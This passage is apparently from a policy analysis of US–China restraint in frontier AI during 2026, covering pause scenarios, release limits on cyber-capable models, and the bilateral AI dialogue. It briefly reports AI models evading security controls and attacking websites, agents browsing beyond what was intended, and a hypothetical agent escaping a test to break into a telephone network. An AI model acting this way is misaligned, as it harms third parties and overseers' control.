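Stopping frontier training would gain time equal to the catch-up period, perhaps four to 20 months. American laboratories could try to lengthen that period by making their existing models harder to distil. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit the record of a conversation with Claude, partly to protect the model's reasoning. The laboratories could also withdraw their best models from sale, but they would lose revenue just when they had stopped developing new products.

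During a US pause, Chinese developers would keep releasing new models and might continue to publish the weights. Once they caught up, their models would set the level of ability available to everyone, and Washington would have to end the pause or accept second place. Most of the pause's benefit would therefore have to come early, for instance from safety research that the laboratories could finish within a few months.

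#### A pause in both countries

China's participation would remove the most obvious way for the pause to fail, but the two governments would have to agree on the capability level at which Chinese developers would stop. If every laboratory froze at its current level, Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. A shared ceiling at today's American level would let Chinese developers catch up before stopping, which seems easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

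Chinese developers could comply with a strict limit on compute for new training runs and still narrow the gap with the United States by fine-tuning old models on answers from American models. An agreement on such a limit would have to allow for this or restrict access to the American models.

Moonshot, Z.ai or anyone else could also publish models they had finished before the pause. Companies in countries outside the agreement could then train those models further. They would probably advance slowly, because they would have fewer chips than the leaders and no new frontier models to learn from.

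#### A pause with release restraint

Limiting the release of weights as well would keep the strongest unpublished models from becoming publicly available. This would be more effective the earlier it began, because it could not affect weights that people already had.

Developers could still publish weakened versions of their models. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training text balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not eliminate the risk. In August, Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. Such warnings give defenders time to repair their software, and they still help after the model is public.

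People would also keep finding better ways to use old weights, so the danger from published models could grow even if both governments kept every promise. The governments could prepare by retesting the best published models every few months, with the newest tools and ample computing power, and warning the owners of vulnerable systems about what they found.

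## Whether China and the United States are already restraining themselves in response to each other

Developers in both countries held back models during 2026, mostly because people could use them in cyberattacks. There is little sign that either country acted because the other had, although the American restrictions came first, in April and June, and the Chinese ones followed in October and November. None of the decisions meets all three conditions of reciprocal restraint (dependence, comparability and visibility).

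### The American restrictions

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing that helps them find and repair flaws in important software. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 200, including the US government.

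Anthropic had reason to impose this restriction regardless of what Chinese developers did, but their progress affected how useful it was. The restriction gave defenders a head start until someone published weights with similar abilities. If the American developer that assessed Z.ai's newest open model in September was right, that head start lasted about five months.

On 9 June Anthropic released two stronger models. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that limited its help with cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, offered to Glasswing members. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes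 the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic called the problem minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing.

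The order had little to do with restraint towards China. It applied to British and Indian users as much as to Chinese ones, and Anthropic did not sell Claude in China anyway. Stopping foreigners from using American technology denies them something but does not require the United States to give anything up, although in this case Americans lost the models too. Relations between Anthropic and the government were also bad. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist.

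The suspension was fairly short. By 16 July, Fortune (2026) was describing Mythos 5 as available to companies in the Glasswing programme.

### The Chinese reductions

The release of Kimi K3 suggests that Chinese developers were not matching American restraint. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July, six weeks after the American order. British and American government testers had just reported, on the website of the US standards agency NIST, that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

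Moonshot was more cautious with K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these changes scored 90.5%. The changes doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro still solved almost nine-tenths as many problems as the other version and did better than K3.

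In Moonshot's table of results, reproduced by IT之家, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the reductions moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. On another cyber test, ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 91 and GPT-6 Astra at 100. No outside tester had confirmed Moonshot's figures when the company announced the model.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This ceiling depends on other developers' progress rather than their restraint. If OpenAI builds a model that is better at attacks, Moonshot can publish a better one too. If the leading laboratories stopped improving their models' cyber abilities, the ceiling would stop rising. Of the four decisions, this one comes closest to a conditional limit, although Moonshot did not offer it in exchange for anything. The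 ceiling may also be very high, because if "frontier" includes models like Mythos 5, Moonshot could give everyone abilities that Anthropic allows only selected organisations to use.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, after limiting the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company filtered out material on writing exploits, on reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and on penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). A longer version of the report, by Sunil and Baptista, adds that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety testing.

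### Comparing the decisions

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview without reducing its abilities, while Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' abilities and intended to make the weakened models available to everyone. Negotiators would struggle to agree on how large a reduction in ability is equivalent to restricting access to 200 organisations.

The two sides could also see different things. Chinese analysts could tell at once that Fable 5 had stopped working, but not what Anthropic's staff were doing with Mythos 5. American analysts can download K3.1 Pro and compare it with K3, and if Moonshot's figures are right, they will find that the newer model is better at attacks. To see Moonshot's restraint, they would have to compare K3.1 Pro with the version that scored 90.5%, which Moonshot has kept to itself.

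| Decision | Depended on the other country? | Comparable with the other side's limits? | Visible to the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | No sign of it | Limits users rather than ability | The restriction is, but not how people use the model |
| 12 June: US suspends foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, it applied to every foreign country | Closer to China's draft export rules than to the Chinese companies' reductions | The shutdown was, but the government gave few reasons |
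| 24 October: Moonshot reduces K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities | Only on how good the best models were | Limits ability rather than users | The published model is, but not the stronger version |
| 4 November: Tencent limits Hy4's cyber training | No sign of it | Limits ability rather than users | Mostly through Tencent's own statements until it publishes the weights |

### Other reasons to hold back

Domestic security could explain all four decisions. Someone with a capable hacking model can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. Tencent would be an obvious target because its WeChat app has over a billion monthly users. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm", according to Ding and Anderson.

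Developers in both countries had also seen models misbehave. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. In October, Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud service had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls. Such incidents can lead rivals to make similar decisions without communicating with each other.

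Legal risk better explains when the Chinese companies acted. Moonshot announced its reductions eight days after the government published its draft export rules. It could hardly have filtered the data, trained the model and tested it in that time, so it must have decided before the draft was published. But officials had reportedly been consulting companies for months, so Moonshot may have known the rules were coming. Tencent's choices also fit the draft closely. It kept the ability to find flaws, which the draft would license, and left out attack tools, some of which the draft would ban. But security specialists make much the same distinction for their own reasons, so the match is only moderate evidence that legal risk influenced Tencent.

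Protecting intellectual property is a much weaker explanation. Removing hacking material from the training data does nothing to protect Moonshot's design, which anyone can study in the published weights. Protecting intellectual property is a more plausible motive for Alibaba's withholding of Qwen4-Max. It may also have been a secondary benefit for Anthropic, because rivals would struggle to distil a model that only about 200 known organisations could use.

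Beijing may also want to keep strong cyber abilities for itself. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as "strategic assets". If so, it would be content for companies to publish weaker models and keep the stronger versions at home, which an American observer might mistake for restraint.

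Moonshot also has commercial reasons to support its safety policy. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), citing Bloomberg, the company raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, may list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, and hopes to reach $2 billion in annualised income by the end of this year. Few of its paying customers need a model that writes exploits, and a major attack using K3.1 Pro could frighten investors. Revenue cannot explain Anthropic's shutdown in June, because the company lost its newest products shortly after filing to go public.

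Chinese companies may also have been copying American ones. Yao used to work for OpenAI, and developers on both sides read each other's safety reports. Copying would be a form of influence, but it does not make Chinese restraint conditional on American restraint. If Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to everyone, Tencent would still face the same Chinese export rules and the same danger to its own users, so it would probably keep Hy4's training as it was.

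### The September dialogue and incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

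ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements of the talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing.

The White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned the dangers of uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reported.

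The channel would be most useful after an accident. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese telephone network, Chinese engineers might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating, but the company would first have to notice the escape and tell its own government.

The channel is less suited to campaigns like that of VAPOR PANDA, the China-linked hacking group. If the group works for the Chinese state, Beijing already knows about the attacks and does not want to discuss them.

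Neither government gives up any technology by joining the dialogue or using the channel. At most, they promise to share information, which they would also need to do if they later agreed on limits.

### From the November talks to the G20

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to continue the dialogue by exchanging "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times, and by discussing how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

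This is the part of the talks closest to release restraint. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods, each government would have a better idea of when the other's models became dangerous. But the governments can share methods without sharing results, and Bessent did not say that either country would withhold a model that failed the tests. In the same remarks, he warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

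Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The American rule restricting rented chips took effect the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to make progress on and could help build trust.

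The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding also fits Xi's call before the September summit for AI to stay under "human control", according to Exame's *EUA e China criam canal de comunicação para incidentes com IA* (2026).

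The military understanding comes closer to reciprocal restraint than any of the companies' decisions. The same rule would apply to both countries, and neither would be likely to keep it if the other put machines in command. However, a rival could not easily check compliance, because an officer who approves a computer's plan in three seconds still counts as "involved" in the decision, and satellites cannot show whether the officer read the plan. The exact terms are also uncertain because they come from Bessent's account in an interview.

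Even if both countries kept to the rule, it would limit only how their armies use AI. They could still build AI as capable as they liked, as long as a person gave the order. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

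Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to settle tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce there. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, so trade will probably take up much of the meeting. On AI, the two governments could make modest but useful progress by naming the officials who run the incident channel and saying what they must report.

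### What the two leaders say about limits

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone "control or stifle" it. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management. The Daily Jagran (2026) contrasts this with a July speech in Shanghai in which Xi said AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance, and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

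The two positions conflict less over the pace of development than over who should make the rules and who should benefit. Xi was asking for wider access and shared governance, and a government could agree to both while still training models as fast as its chips allowed.

China came closest to answering this question directly on 14 September, after Amodei called for frontier AI development to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* includes more of what the reporter asked, which also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security. Guo may have been rejecting that claim more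 than the idea of a slowdown.

He was milder the following day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and said that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. He wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. He also pointed to a new edition of China's AI safety framework, published the day before, which updates its classification of risks. He did not say in either answer whether China would accept a limit on development if the United States accepted one.

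Trump was more hostile to a slowdown. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that, on the day of Guo's first answer, Trump said the United States had to beat China and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Drawing on Bloomberg, Mint adds that senior figures in Chinese AI have generally not called for slower development, unlike some of their American counterparts. If the Chinese government wanted a limit, it would therefore have to impose it on companies that had not asked for one, whereas several leading American developers are asking Trump to act.

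### Whether release restraint could lead to limits on development

Hy4 is the best reason to think that restraint in releasing models could grow into restraint in developing them. Moonshot trained a stronger version of K3.1 Pro for comparison, so the company already has the stronger capability. Tencent has not described a stronger Hy4. If it never trained one, it showed a small form of development restraint by choosing not to build the capability. According to Ding and Anderson, an official at China's main economic planning agency told reporters in November that the country intended to build security measures into the development process. Regulators who began by checking training data for hacking material could later ask how large a training run would be.

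Release decisions also give governments a reason to develop tests. If the US–China dialogue produced a test that both countries trusted, they could use it to limit what developers train as well as what they publish.

Strict release rules could also discourage development by reducing revenue. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion training a model that it expects to earn $250 million a month, after running costs, for eight months before a better one replaces it, or $2 billion in total. If a rule delays the release by two months and the replacement still arrives on schedule, the laboratory earns $1.5 billion and makes a profit. If the delay is five months, it earns $750 million and would have done better not to train the model. Anthropic made a related point in June, saying that applying the government's standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

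A laboratory can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which weakens this argument. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and had an upgrade ready for the same group of organisations in June. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only three months after K3, and the newer model was better at attacks even with the reductions. Becoming more careful about releases does not seem to have slowed either company down.

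Restraint in releasing models could even make limits on development less likely. If fewer criminals get hold of dangerous models, fewer attacks will alarm the public, and governments will feel less pressure to take harder steps such as limiting development, while laboratories keep improving the models they haven't released.

Something similar happened with nuclear tests. Commentators now compare the AI channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963. That August the two countries signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public alarm, but both countries then tested underground and went on developing new warheads. A treaty against all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has never come into force. The United States and China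 are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it.

The events of 2026 fit the sceptical view better, since developers in both countries kept improving their models while restricting releases. Moonshot's ceiling could become the basis of a real exchange if Beijing made it conditional. For instance, Beijing could offer to hold all Chinese open-weight models below an agreed cyber score for as long as American laboratories trained nothing above a higher score. American negotiators would then have to ask what Moonshot was allowed to train without releasing.
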